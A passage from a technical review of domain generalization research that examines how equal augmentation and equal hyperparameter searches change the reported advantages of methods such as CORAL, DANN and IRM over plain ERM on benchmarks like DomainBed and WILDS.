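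DG-MMLD, Epi-FCR and DDAIG also kept the settings from their original papers, which their inventors had chosen without style transfer. The best weight for an additional penalty may be lower once an augmentation has removed part of the model's dependence on style. Retuning could reduce DG-MMLD's alignment term until the method behaved almost like the baseline, so part of its 1.63-point deficit may come from unsuitable settings. Compute was also unequal, but this probably favoured the methods, since most of them train additional networks.

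Each result is an average of only three runs. If ResNet-18 results vary as much as the AlexNet baseline did, the standard error of a difference between two such averages is about 0.9 points, so the deficits of Rotation and DDAIG could be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that the leads disappeared under strong augmentation, but weaker evidence that the methods then hurt performance.

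### Equal augmentation with separate tuning

The objection about tuning does not apply to a larger comparison, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), because Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tuned every method separately on every dataset by random search. For image classification, they trained all methods with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and changes of contrast, and Cutout, which blanks out a random part of the image. They also trained ERM without these augmentations. They chose settings using labelled validation images from domains other than the training and test domains.

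The task was domain adaptation. Every method except ERM also trained on unlabelled images, which came from the test domains for Camelyon17 and FMoW and from additional cameras for iWildCam. CORAL and DANN align the features of these images with those of the labelled ones. In Noisy Student, a first model labels the unlabelled images, and a second model trains on them with strong augmentation. SwAV pretrains the network on the unlabelled images by teaching it to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster. The scores below are percentages on the test domains, using each dataset's own metric.

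| Dataset | ERM, no augmentation | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.6 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| FMoW | 33.7 | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.8 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 91.4 |

CORAL and DANN together have six results in this table. Four of them are better than ERM without augmentation, by up to 7.1 points, but none is better than ERM with augmentation. A paper that augmented its own method and copied an unaugmented baseline could therefore report a 7.1-point gain for CORAL on Camelyon17. With equal augmentation, CORAL is 4.1 points worse than ERM. Standard deviations across runs on Camelyon17 are about 7 points for both CORAL and ERM, so the exact size of either difference is uncertain.

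Sagawa and colleagues did not report CORAL and DANN without augmentation, so we cannot compute the interaction between method and augmentation. The methods may never have had a lead on these datasets. That seems to be the case for PovertyMap, where the task is to estimate wealth from satellite images. ERM's correlation there was 0.50 without augmentation and 0.49 with it, while the other methods reached only 0.30 to 0.45. Something other than augmentation must explain why they trail.

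Faulty code is unlikely to explain the results for most of the methods. When the researchers tested their implementations on DomainNet, training on photos and testing on sketches, all except CORAL outperformed ERM. A shared accuracy ceiling is also unlikely, because ERM reached 44.0 on iWildCam and 58.7 on FMoW when it was given the true labels of the additional images, far above any method without those labels.

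Noisy Student and SwAV kept clear leads on Camelyon17 and FMoW. Both rely on augmentation, and both were trained on unlabelled images from the test domains, so their success doesn't show that a domain generalization method could do the same. On iWildCam, where the unlabelled images came from other cameras, neither beat augmented ERM.

### Augmentations designed for one shift

In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) studied augmentations designed for an expected shift, unlike RandAugment and Cutout, which were not made for hospital or camera-trap images. They point out that some features that vary between domains can help to identify the label. The vegetation in a camera-trap photo reveals the habitat, which helps to identify the animal, since wild elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests. The number of trees in the background also varies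 between cameras, but it has no general connection with the species.

A targeted augmentation randomises the misleading features that vary between domains and keeps the useful ones. Generic augmentations, such as flips, often change neither kind. Augmentations designed for full domain invariance try to randomise both kinds.

Gao and colleagues compare the three approaches in a linear model. Each domain has some attributes that affect the label, such as habitat, and others that do not, such as the number of trees. Across all possible domains, the second group is unrelated to the label, but in a small set of training domains some of these attributes will correlate with it by coincidence. If the only two cameras in the savanna both face a fallen tree, the tree appears to predict savanna animals, and more photos from those cameras cannot correct this.

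Let $D$ be the number of training domains and $p_{\text{dom}}$ the number of features that vary between domains. With unlimited images per domain and $D < p_{\text{dom}}$, the expected error of ERM exceeds that of the best possible linear predictor by at least

$$C\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

where $C$ depends on how strongly the domain's attributes affect the label. The bound comes from counting directions. $D$ domains can differ from one another in at most $D$ independent directions of the feature space, and ERM has no way to learn how the label depends on domains in the remaining ones. Generic augmentation leaves this bound unchanged. Randomising every feature that varies between domains makes the excess error exactly $C$, however many training domains there are, because the model loses the useful features too. With targeted augmentation, only the useful features still matter,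 and the excess error falls roughly as $\log D / D$ once there are enough domains.

The researchers' simulations use 5 useful and 500 misleading features, with ten times as much variance between domains as within them. For these settings and 200 training domains, the theory gives an excess error of at least 0.60 $C$ without augmentation or with a generic one, exactly $C$ with full invariance, and at most about 0.06 $C$ with targeted augmentation. The theory assumes unlimited images, but in a simulation with only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation did help by keeping the model from memorising individual examples.

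For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out the animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds from the training set. This raised macro F1 on new cameras from 30.2 to 34.7. Using only backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat, raised it to 36.5. The best other approach they tested reached 33.3. For Camelyon17, they randomly changed the colours of the two tissue stains and reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative.

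The alternatives included DANN, CORAL and IRM, but they were run without the targeted augmentations, so the comparison can't show whether CORAL would add anything to pasted backgrounds. The choice of augmentation can still matter more than the choice of algorithm, since most of the invariance methods on iWildCam did worse than ERM with no augmentation. The targeted augmentations also used information that wasn't given to the algorithms, such as the outline of each animal and the knowledge that stain colour is misleading.

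The 15.2-point lead on Camelyon17 also depends on the choice of baseline. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 82.0% with RandAugment and Cutout, which would reduce the lead to 8.5 points. The two papers use different set-ups, and results on this dataset vary widely between runs, but a 15-point lead over one set of baselines does not imply the same lead over generic augmentation.

*Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, August 2026) reports similar results on tissue slides with a simpler colour augmentation called Colorist. Colorist applies the AdaIN formula directly to an image's red, green and blue values, with no neural network. Each colour channel of a training image takes on the mean and standard deviation of that channel in another training image. The paper applies Colorist to 30% of images. On Camelyon17, it raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies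 for each class, from 63% to 93%, while ordinary colour jitter reached 94%. Colorist had a clearer advantage when the test slides came from a different staining process and a different organ, where it reached 87%, compared with 71% for colour jitter and 61% for no augmentation.

Averaged over all the medical datasets, colour matching reached 58%, the best other augmentation 55%, and the best OOD method 49%. Doerrich and colleagues ran the OOD methods at default settings and did not combine them with colour matching, so again one of the four results is missing. The table's two baselines also disagree. On Camelyon17, the unaugmented baseline scores 63% and ERM as run with the OOD methods scores 79%, although both should be ordinary training. This 16-point gap is larger than any gap between the OOD methods, which differ by at most 11 points. The 9-point lead of colour matching over the best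 OOD method must therefore include an unknown contribution from differences in set-up.

The researchers chose the 30% rate by comparing accuracy on the test sets, which is a form of oracle selection. This probably gave them little advantage, because OOD accuracy fell by only 0.8 points when they applied colour matching to every image. Accuracy on familiar data fell more, from 79.5% to 75.8%, which is below the 78.7% they obtained without augmentation.

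### Wider ranges and more styles

Researchers who don't know how the test images will differ from the training images can make generic transformations stronger. Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, trained ERM with several augmentations on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. One of them, TrivialAugment, applies one random operation at a random strength to each image. They tested it with its usual range of strengths and with a wider one. The table gives averages over the five datasets with a ResNet-50.

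| Augmentation used with ERM | OOD accuracy | Accuracy on the training domains |
|---|---|---|
| Flips, crops and slight colour jitter | 64.2% | not in the comparison |
| RandAugment | 64.3% | 84.2% |
| TrivialAugment, usual range | 64.7% | 84.4% |
| AutoAugment | 64.9% | 83.9% |
| TrivialAugment, wider range | 65.0% | 84.0% |

The best and worst OOD results are only 0.8 points apart, but that is enough to change whether ERM beats CORAL. CORAL's score of 64.5%, which the researchers took from earlier work, is 0.3 points above ERM with weak augmentation and 0.5 points below ERM with the wider range. The experiment does not include CORAL with the wider range, so it cannot show that CORAL's contribution disappears when both methods use it.

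Stronger augmentation did not help on every dataset. The wider range raised accuracy by 1.4 points on PACS and 1.3 on OfficeHome but lowered it by 0.3 on DomainNet. RandAugment lowered accuracy on TerraIncognita from 47.8% to 44.7%. The two augmentations with the highest OOD accuracy also had the lowest accuracy on the training domains. A researcher choosing among the four stronger augmentations by training-domain validation would have picked TrivialAugment with its usual range and lost 0.3 points of OOD accuracy. The same problem is much more severe in the two-feature example in the previous section.

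Very strong transformations can make an image unrecognisable. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues therefore produce a weak and a strong version of each image and keep the one with the higher reward:

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{div}} - \lambda\,R_{\text{con}}$$

In the variant that doesn't use domain labels, $R_{\text{div}}$ is the loss of the current classifier on the altered image, so the reward favours images that are still difficult. $R_{\text{con}}$ is the loss of a second classifier, whose weights are a running average of the first one's. If this more stable classifier also misclassifies the image, the alteration has probably destroyed the content. $\lambda$ sets the balance between $R_{\text{div}}$ and $R_{\text{con}}$.

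This selection raised average accuracy to 65.2%, only 0.2 points more than using every strong transformation. Making the final predictions with the weight-averaged classifier raised it to 67.0%. The main comparison has no ERM run with averaged weights, so most of the 2.8-point lead over ERM could come from averaging, which counts as part of the training budget.

More variety in the styles can have a much larger effect when the training images are artificial. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on street scenes from a video game and tested them on three sets of real photographs. The networks had to assign a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. The score, mean intersection over union, measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.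 Labeling pixels is a different task from image classification, but the researchers changed one aspect of the augmentation at a time, which few other studies do.

With a ResNet-18, the average score was 23.1 without style transfer and 32.5 when each image was repainted in one of 10,000 painting styles. A pool of 15 styles, as in earlier work, helped much less and had no clear advantage over ordinary colour jitter. Making three versions of each image from those 15 styles also helped less than enlarging the pool. Paintings with simple and complex textures gave almost the same scores, between 32.1 and 32.2. The full recipe, which adds unaltered images, several versions of each image and colour jitter, reached 34.4.

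In a test with larger networks, the measured gain from the full recipe depended heavily on the baseline. A ResNet-50 scored 31.5 with no style or colour augmentation, 37.9 with colour jitter and 40.7 with the full recipe, so the recipe gained 9.2 points over the first baseline but only 2.8 over colour jitter. Colour jitter accounted for a smaller part of the improvement with a transformer, which scored 35.1, 36.5 and 40.0 in the same three settings.

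Paintings also worked better than styles taken from the real photographs in the test datasets. Gao and colleagues found instead that keeping backgrounds realistic helped on iWildCam, but this difference probably comes from the tasks. The style of a street scene has little to do with which pixels show the road, so randomising it removes nothing useful, whereas the background of a camera-trap photo contains information about the animal.

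Eisenhardt and colleagues took rival methods' scores from published papers and did not retrain those methods with their own augmentation. With a ResNet-101, their recipe scored 41.4, while three methods that add alignment modules or other losses had published scores of 42.4, 44.9 and 47.5. These three methods may do something that style augmentation cannot, or part of their lead may come from other differences in training. Finding out would require training them with the same 10,000 styles.

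### Augmentation guided by gradients

Targeted augmentations need a person who understands the dataset. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, tried to automate the choice using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. The phase carries most of the shapes, while the amplitudes carry much of the style. Their augmentation mixes the amplitudes of a training image $x_1$ with those of an image $x_2$ from the test domain and keeps the phase of $x_1$:

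$$A_{\text{mix}} = (1-M)\,A(x_1) + M\,A(x_2)$$

The mixing weight $M$ differs from wave to wave. The training program computes how sensitive the classification loss is to each wave's amplitude, and mixes more strongly where the sensitivity is higher. If a network relies heavily on one frequency, perhaps because of a particular camera, the program alters that frequency most. It then blends the result with a pixel-by-pixel mixture of the two images, which restores some fine detail.

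D-GAP reached 36.8 on iWildCam, compared with 34.7 for the best generic alternative, and 89.0% on PACS with a ResNet-18, compared with 87.9%. It uses unlabelled images from the test domain, so these are domain adaptation results and are not directly comparable with the 36.5 that Gao and colleagues reached on iWildCam without any images from the test cameras. Wang and colleagues compared D-GAP with DANN, CORAL and other methods but did not report results for any of them with D-GAP's augmentation. Compute also differed, since a training step took 90 milliseconds with D-GAP and 24 with ERM.

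Their ablation shows that giving every method the same augmentation can make a comparison poor if the augmentation is badly chosen. Their network reached 91.4% on Camelyon17 without augmentation. Mixing only the pixels lowered this to 69.8%, while the full method reached 96.4%. If researchers gave every method the pixel mixture, the baseline would score more than 20 points below what it could reach without augmentation.

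The starting accuracy of 91.4% is also far above the unaugmented baselines in the other Camelyon17 studies. Wang and colleagues started from a pretrained network and trained only its last layer before adjusting the rest. Gao and colleagues tested their stain augmentation on CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and captions, and their starting accuracy was even higher.

| Study | Augmentation | Without it | With it | Gain |
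|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doerrich and colleagues | colour matching | 63% | 93% | 30 points |
| Sagawa and colleagues | RandAugment and Cutout | 70.8% | 82.0% | 11.2 points |
| Wang and colleagues | D-GAP | 91.4% | 96.4% | 5.0 points |
| Gao and colleagues, with CLIP | stain colour jitter | 96.0% | 97.1% | 1.1 points |

The gain in points shrinks as the starting accuracy rises, partly because fewer errors remain. The share of errors that the augmentation removed falls less regularly, from 81% to 38%, 58% and 28%. The augmentations, networks and training procedures all differ between these studies, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. But an augmentation that adds 30 points to one baseline may add very little to another, and the gain from an OOD method tested on the same dataset may also depend on the baseline.

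## What an equal hyperparameter search does to the ranking

Trying more hyperparameter settings and keeping the best one raises the reported score, even if the method stays the same. A fair comparison therefore depends on how many trials each method received and how researchers chose among them.

### The best of n trials

Suppose a random search trains a method with $n$ settings, each drawn independently from the same ranges. The best validation accuracy is at most $v$ only if all $n$ accuracies are at most $v$, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, use this to calculate the expected best accuracy:

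$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_n^*\big] = \sum_v v\,\Big(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\Big)$$

Here $V$ is the validation accuracy with one random hyperparameter setting, $V_n^*$ is the highest validation accuracy among $n$ such settings, and the bracket is the probability that this highest accuracy is exactly $v$.

Suppose two identical methods each have an accuracy that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60% and 70%, depending on the hyperparameters. The expected best of $n$ trials is $60 + 10n/(n+1)$, which gives 65% for one trial, 68.3% for five, 69.5% for 20 and 69.9% for 100. If a paper's own method gets 20 trials and the baseline gets one, the reported gap will average 4.5 points even though the methods are the same. The first few trials matter most, so 20 trials against five gives a false gap of 1.2 points, and 100 against 20 gives only 0.4.

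When two methods do differ, the search budget can determine which one scores higher. Dodge and colleagues trained logistic regression and a small convolutional network to classify sentences by sentiment, trying 50 random hyperparameter settings for each. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the network did with more. They recommend that papers report the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number run, which requires no extra training.

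Their estimate of this curve is too low on average, as *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves. It is the average best of $n$ accuracies drawn with replacement from the observed ones, so a draw can miss the top one. In the uniform example, estimating the expected best of 20 from 20 trials gives 69.3% on average instead of 69.5%. Tang and colleagues remove the bias by averaging the best accuracy over all sets of $n$ different trials. The bias matters because many gaps between OOD methods are below one point, and in one of Tang and colleagues' simulations it reversed the order of two text classifiers. They also found that the usual resampling method produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands for the whole curve that do have the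 stated coverage.

### How much of the advantage reaches the test domain

These formulas describe the validation score. In domain generalization the reported number is accuracy on another domain, and a setting that does well in validation may do no better there. If OOD accuracy $A$ rises in a straight line with validation accuracy across settings, on average, the benefit of the search is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{chosen}}] - \mathbb{E}[A] = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_V}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] - \mathbb{E}[V]\Big)$$

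where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two accuracies across settings, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_V$ are their standard deviations. If the standard deviations are equal, the false gap of 4.5 points shrinks to 2.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and disappears at zero. With a negative correlation, a longer search makes OOD accuracy worse. The two-feature example in the section on invariance was such a case, since the augmentation that helped most in the test domain lowered accuracy on the training domains.

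An experiment by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz shows how weak the connection can be. They searched 20 hyperparameter settings for ERM on PACS, and in a separate search they tried 100.

| Selection rule | 20 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Oracle selection | 86.7% | 88.0% |

Oracle selection gained 1.3 points from the longer search, so the search did find better settings. Training-domain validation did not pick them and gained nothing. A large, unreported tuning budget is therefore most misleading in a paper that also selects on the test domain, because almost all of the search's gain ends up in the reported result.

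### Methods that contain ERM

Many OOD methods, like IRM, reduce to ERM when their penalty weight $\lambda$ is zero, so a search over their settings can also cover all of ERM's. With enough trials and a perfect selection rule, such a method could never score below ERM, and if the penalty were useless, the search would return ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as the reason most of the methods they tested can match ERM. A result close to ERM's is therefore weak evidence that the penalty had any effect.

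A finite search can still miss the ERM-like settings. DomainBed never sets the penalty weights to zero. It draws IRM's $\lambda$ from between 0.1 and 100,000, spread evenly over six powers of ten, and DANN's from between 0.01 and 100. Suppose IRM behaves like ERM whenever $\lambda$ is below 1, which is true of one draw in six, and a quarter of all combinations of the other hyperparameters, such as learning rate and batch size, work well. ERM then has a 99.7% chance of finding a good combination in 20 trials. IRM has only a 57% chance, because it needs a good combination and a small $\lambda$ in the same trial. If its penalty were useless, IRM would therefore score below ERM on average, even though ERM is just IRM with $\lambda = 0$.

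*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimizing the loss and a method's penalty together can leave the training loss higher than it needs to be, which lowers accuracy both in and out of distribution. In its comparison, ERM had higher OOD accuracy on most problems, but the dedicated methods lost less accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar data. The paper proposes minimizing the penalty only under the condition that the ordinary loss still converges. The penalty could then help select among good ERM solutions instead of raising the training loss.

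### The DomainBed experiment

The 2021 conference version of the DomainBed study compares ERM with 13 other algorithms on the first five datasets in the benchmark table above, plus Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST. On the five photo and drawing datasets, every algorithm starts from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and uses the same crops, flips, colour jitter and occasional greyscale conversion. On the two MNIST datasets, the algorithms use a small network and no augmentation.

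For each algorithm and test domain, the testbed draws 20 random combinations of all hyperparameters, including those that every algorithm shares, such as the learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the entire study three times with new hyperparameter settings, initial weights and data splits, which meant training 58,000 models. Many papers pick one setting and rerun only that one with different random seeds. When the search is repeated too, the standard errors include the variation from randomly drawn hyperparameters, so a method that won because it happened to get a good $\lambda$ will show a large standard error.

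On four datasets (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Rotated MNIST), DomainBed's ERM averaged 81.9%, compared with 81.6% for the best published competitor on each one. Part of ERM's lead comes from its larger backbone, because some of the earlier papers used a ResNet-18. Backbone size can't explain the result on PACS, where the best published method, RSC (representation self-challenging), also used a ResNet-50. RSC keeps switching off the most active features during training so that the network has to learn others. Its published accuracy was 87.8%, 2.3 points above DomainBed's ERM. When DomainBed reran RSC with the same hyperparameter search as the other methods, it reached 85.2% (± 0.9), 0.3 points below ERM.

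The search doesn't explain why RSC lost 2.6 points, but ERM reached 88.0% with 100 trials and oracle selection, slightly more than the published RSC result. Tuning alone can therefore produce a lead of that size on PACS.

### Reading the averages again

The table shows ERM's average accuracy and how far nine of the 13 rivals are from it. The first column uses the averages that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report. The other two are recalculated from their results, leaving out the digit datasets. Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains, and SagNet (style-agnostic network) randomizes the style of an image's features but keeps their content.

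| Method | Seven datasets, training-domain validation | Five datasets, training-domain validation | Five datasets, oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (accuracy) | 66.6% | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| CORAL | +0.9 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| SagNet | +0.6 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| MLDG | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Mixup | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| RSC | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| DANN | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| IRM | −1.2 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
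| GroupDRO | −1.8 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| MMD | −3.3 | −4.5 | −3.6 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point, and that no improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level. The one-point figure depends on which datasets go into the average, because two of the seven leave little room for methods to differ and so make them all look more alike. With training-domain validation, nearly all methods score between 51% and 52% on Colored MNIST and about 98% on Rotated MNIST, and CORAL ties with ERM on both. On the other five datasets, CORAL's lead over ERM adds up to 6.3 points, an average of 0.9 across all seven datasets or 1.3 across those five.

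CORAL's 1.3-point lead is about 2.8 standard errors if we treat the standard errors of the datasets as independent. With only three repetitions per method, that is borderline significant. Picking CORAL as the best of 13 rivals after seeing the results also inflates its score. If all the rivals were equally good and each seven-dataset average had a standard error of 0.2 points, we would still expect the top score to be about 0.3 points too high. The evidence for CORAL's average lead is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

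CORAL looks strongest on OfficeHome, where it scores 68.7% (± 0.3) and ERM scores 66.5% (± 0.3). The difference of 2.2 points is about five standard errors. With 65 comparisons (13 methods against ERM on five datasets), a few large differences will occur by chance, but seldom one this large. Someone whose problem resembled OfficeHome would have a reasonable case for trying CORAL, though the overall average doesn't show CORAL's advantage there.

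Other leads dissolve on inspection. SagNet has the highest accuracy on TerraIncognita, 48.6% (± 1.0), compared with ERM's 46.1% (± 1.8). The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.0^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.1$$

so the 2.5-point lead is only about 1.2 standard errors. The later rerun of ERM in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, mentioned in the first section, reached 49.0%, which is above SagNet's result. With oracle selection, ERM scores 53.0% on this dataset and SagNet 52.5%.

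Low averages also need care, because one poor result can make a method look weak overall when there are only a handful of benchmarks. MMD averages 4.5 points below ERM across five datasets, mostly because of DomainNet, where it scored 23.4% and ERM scored 40.9%. On the other four, it trails by only about 1.3 points on average.

### How the selection rule can hide a method

An equal search can still be unfair if the rule for choosing among the trials favours one method. The clearest example is Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label well in training but is misleading in one test domain.

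| Colored MNIST | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three test domains, training-domain validation | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Average of three test domains, oracle selection | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| Domain with reversed colours, training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Domain with reversed colours, oracle selection | 28.7% | 58.5% |

Both rows for a given test domain come from the same 20 random settings. Some of the IRM settings worked, but training-domain validation did not select them, because colour predicts the label better than shape does on held-out training images (85% against 75%). The more IRM ignores colour, the lower its validation accuracy. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that IRM does nothing.

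A user could not find those settings without the oracle, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. On this view, IRM still needs such a rule, and until it has one, 52.0% is a fair estimate of its performance on this dataset.

*Moment Alignment* (2025) instead calls oracle selection the more realistic rule, because hardly anyone would deploy a model without first checking it on at least a little data from the new domain. That may well be true in practice, but someone who has labelled images from the new domain could also train on them, and the task would then no longer be domain generalization.

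DomainBed also tried a third rule, leave-one-domain-out validation. The testbed trains each setting several times, leaving out a different training domain each time, and keeps the setting that does best on the domains left out. This rule lowered ERM's average over the seven datasets from 66.6% to 63.2%, even though it seems closer to the real task. On TerraIncognita, ERM's accuracy was 41.4% with this rule, 46.1% with training-domain validation and 53.0% with the oracle. That 11.6-point range is wider than the 6.4-point gap between the best and worst of all 14 algorithms on that dataset under training-domain validation.

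Under leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL averaged 65.0%, 1.8 points more than ERM. This result, from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's own table, contradicts their statement that no method gains more than one point over ERM under any of the model selection rules. Much of the difference comes from TerraIncognita and Colored MNIST, where results vary widely between repetitions.

### Are twenty trials enough?

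Drawing all hyperparameters at once puts methods with many of them at a disadvantage. ERM has four in DomainBed: the learning rate, the batch size, dropout (randomly switching off features) and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. DANN has nine more, because its second network needs its own learning rate, size and regularization, and the adversarial training between the two networks also has settings. If each of the nine has an 80% chance of getting an acceptable value, only 13% of draws are acceptable on all nine, which is on average fewer than three of the 20. In the uniform example above, the best of three trials is expected to score 67.5% and the best of 20 is expected to score 69.5%, so DANN would trail by two points even if it were as good as ERM.

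Results on VLCS give some evidence that training-domain validation missed better settings for DANN. DANN reached 79.7% with oracle selection, 2.1 points above ERM, but its lead was 1.1 points with training-domain validation.

MMD scored 23.4% on DomainNet, with a standard error of 9.5 points. Having too many settings to search can't explain the low score, since the search varies only one more for MMD than for ERM. An error that large from three repetitions would fit two that reached about 33% and one that failed almost completely. Even 33% would be about 8 points below ERM. GroupDRO scored 33.3% on the same dataset with an error of only 0.2 points, so its deficit was not due to luck.

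Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reply that running more than 20 trials did not significantly improve their results. Their evidence is the 100-trial search described earlier, which covers only ERM on PACS. ERM has the fewest settings, so it should need the fewest trials. The search shows that their ERM baseline was not undertuned, at least under training-domain validation, but it can't show that DANN was fully tuned.

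Whether an equal hyperparameter search is fair depends on the question. For someone who can run only 20 trials, the best method is the one that performs best after 20 trials, so a method that is hard to tune is worse. Testing whether aligning features helps at all requires each method at its best, and 20 joint trials may be too few for that. DomainBed is much better suited to the first question than the second. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that a negative result holds only for the setting in which it was obtained.

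### Complexity as an explanation

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that 20 trials and three repetitions were far too few to tune deep networks reliably, and that this made the ranking erratic. They also suggest that such different methods score so similarly because each mainly changes the complexity of the function the network learns, which ordinary regularization can also do.

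Their theory bounds the expected loss on new domains. Let $D$ be the number of training domains and $m$ the number of images in each, and let $\mathcal{R}$ measure complexity by how well a class of models can fit random labels. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$L_{\text{new}} \le L_{\text{train}} + 2\mathcal{R}_{mD} + 2\mathcal{R}_{D} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mD}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2D}}$$

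The terms $\mathcal{R}_{D}$ and $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2D)}$ depend on the number of domains, regardless of how many images each one has. The usual bound for familiar data doesn't include them, which suggests that a model meant for new domains should be simpler. The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee on benchmarks such as PACS. With three training domains and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone is about 2.4, although the loss is assumed not to exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take roughly 1,660 training domains. The bound also assumes that domains are random draws from some larger population, which is hard to justify for art, cartoons, photos and sketches.

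The experiments are more persuasive. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed features from DINO, a network pretrained on unlabeled images. A linear classifier has a single setting for its complexity, so they could try a wide range of values without the randomness of deep training. On all six datasets, the value that worked best on a new domain gave a simpler model than the value that worked best on the training domains.

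Li and colleagues also compared two rules for selecting hyperparameters. When they chose the setting on held-out training domains, accuracy was 74.3% on PACS and 45.4% on TerraIncognita. When they used training-domain validation, which holds out images from the same domains used for training, accuracy was 70.6% and 38.8%. The two rules performed equally well on VLCS. DomainBed had found that training-domain validation did better, which Li and colleagues attributed to noise in the tuning of deep networks. That explanation is plausible, given how much ERM's results on TerraIncognita varied, but their own test doesn't prove it because it used only linear models.

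In another experiment, they trained small two-layer networks on fixed features with ERM and seven OOD methods, using five random settings for each, and measured each network's complexity. Accuracy on new domains varied with complexity in much the same way for all the methods. Checkpoints from ERM alone, saved every 300 steps, covered a similar range of complexity and a similar range of accuracy, about 6 points on PACS. The number of training steps could therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm. This is a correlation in small networks, and it doesn't rule out that some methods do better than others at the same complexity.

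If penalties help mostly by regularizing the network, ERM would catch up when the search includes enough weight decay or early stopping. However, training-domain validation tends to choose too little regularization. A method with regularization built in would therefore keep a lead under that rule and lose it under oracle selection, which can find the right amount for ERM too. Under oracle selection, CORAL's lead across the five datasets shrinks from 1.3 to 0.6 points, and SagNet's from 0.9 to zero. This fits the explanation, though noise on TerraIncognita could produce the same pattern.

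### Later uses of the testbed

Researchers have continued to add methods to DomainBed, and the gaps between methods have mostly stayed small when they followed its protocol. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) tested EQRM, which lowers the loss that most domains stay below instead of the average loss. EQRM reached 64.1% over the five datasets, between ERM's 63.3% and CORAL's 64.6%. The paper's ERM and CORAL results match the original DomainBed results to the decimal, so they were probably copied from there.

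On Colored MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues found that training with plain ERM before switching on IRM's penalty matters more than most settings in a typical search. When they trained from random initial weights and tried five values of the penalty weight $\lambda$, IRM reached 52.5% accuracy in the test domain, where the colours are reversed. With the ERM warm-up, it reached 69.7%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey images. ERM alone stayed at 27.9%. DomainBed's search does include the length of IRM's warm-up, but a single trial has to draw good values for both that length and $\lambda$. Eastwood and colleagues also object to ranking methods by average accuracy, and argue that methods differ in how badly they do on their worst domains.

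Few laboratories can train tens of thousands of networks, so many papers shorten the search. *Moment Alignment* tried five settings per algorithm instead of 20, which still took about ten days on four GPUs, and argues that the comparison is fair because the limit applies to every algorithm. But an equal cut hurts algorithms more if they are sensitive to their settings. If accuracies follow a normal distribution across settings, the expected best of 20 is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of five is 1.16. The shorter search therefore lowers expected validation accuracy by 0.7 points for a stable method with a standard deviation of one point, and by 2.1 points for a sensitive method with a standard deviation of three. This favours the stable method by 1.4 points, which is more than CORAL's lead over ERM. How much of that advantage appears in the results again depends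 on the selection rule.

Other papers save compute by tuning only the hyperparameters that their method adds. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) fixes the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, and tunes the weights of its two penalties over three values each. *Learn to Preserve and Diversify* (2024) keeps all the shared settings fixed and tries three values for the number of modules it adds to the network. ERM then has nothing left to tune and gets one trial, while the new method gets three or as many as nine. This favours the new method, though probably by less than in the uniform example, because changing only a penalty weight moves accuracy less than changing everything at once. Giving ERM the same number of trials to tune its learning rate or weight decay would make the comparison fair with little extra compute.

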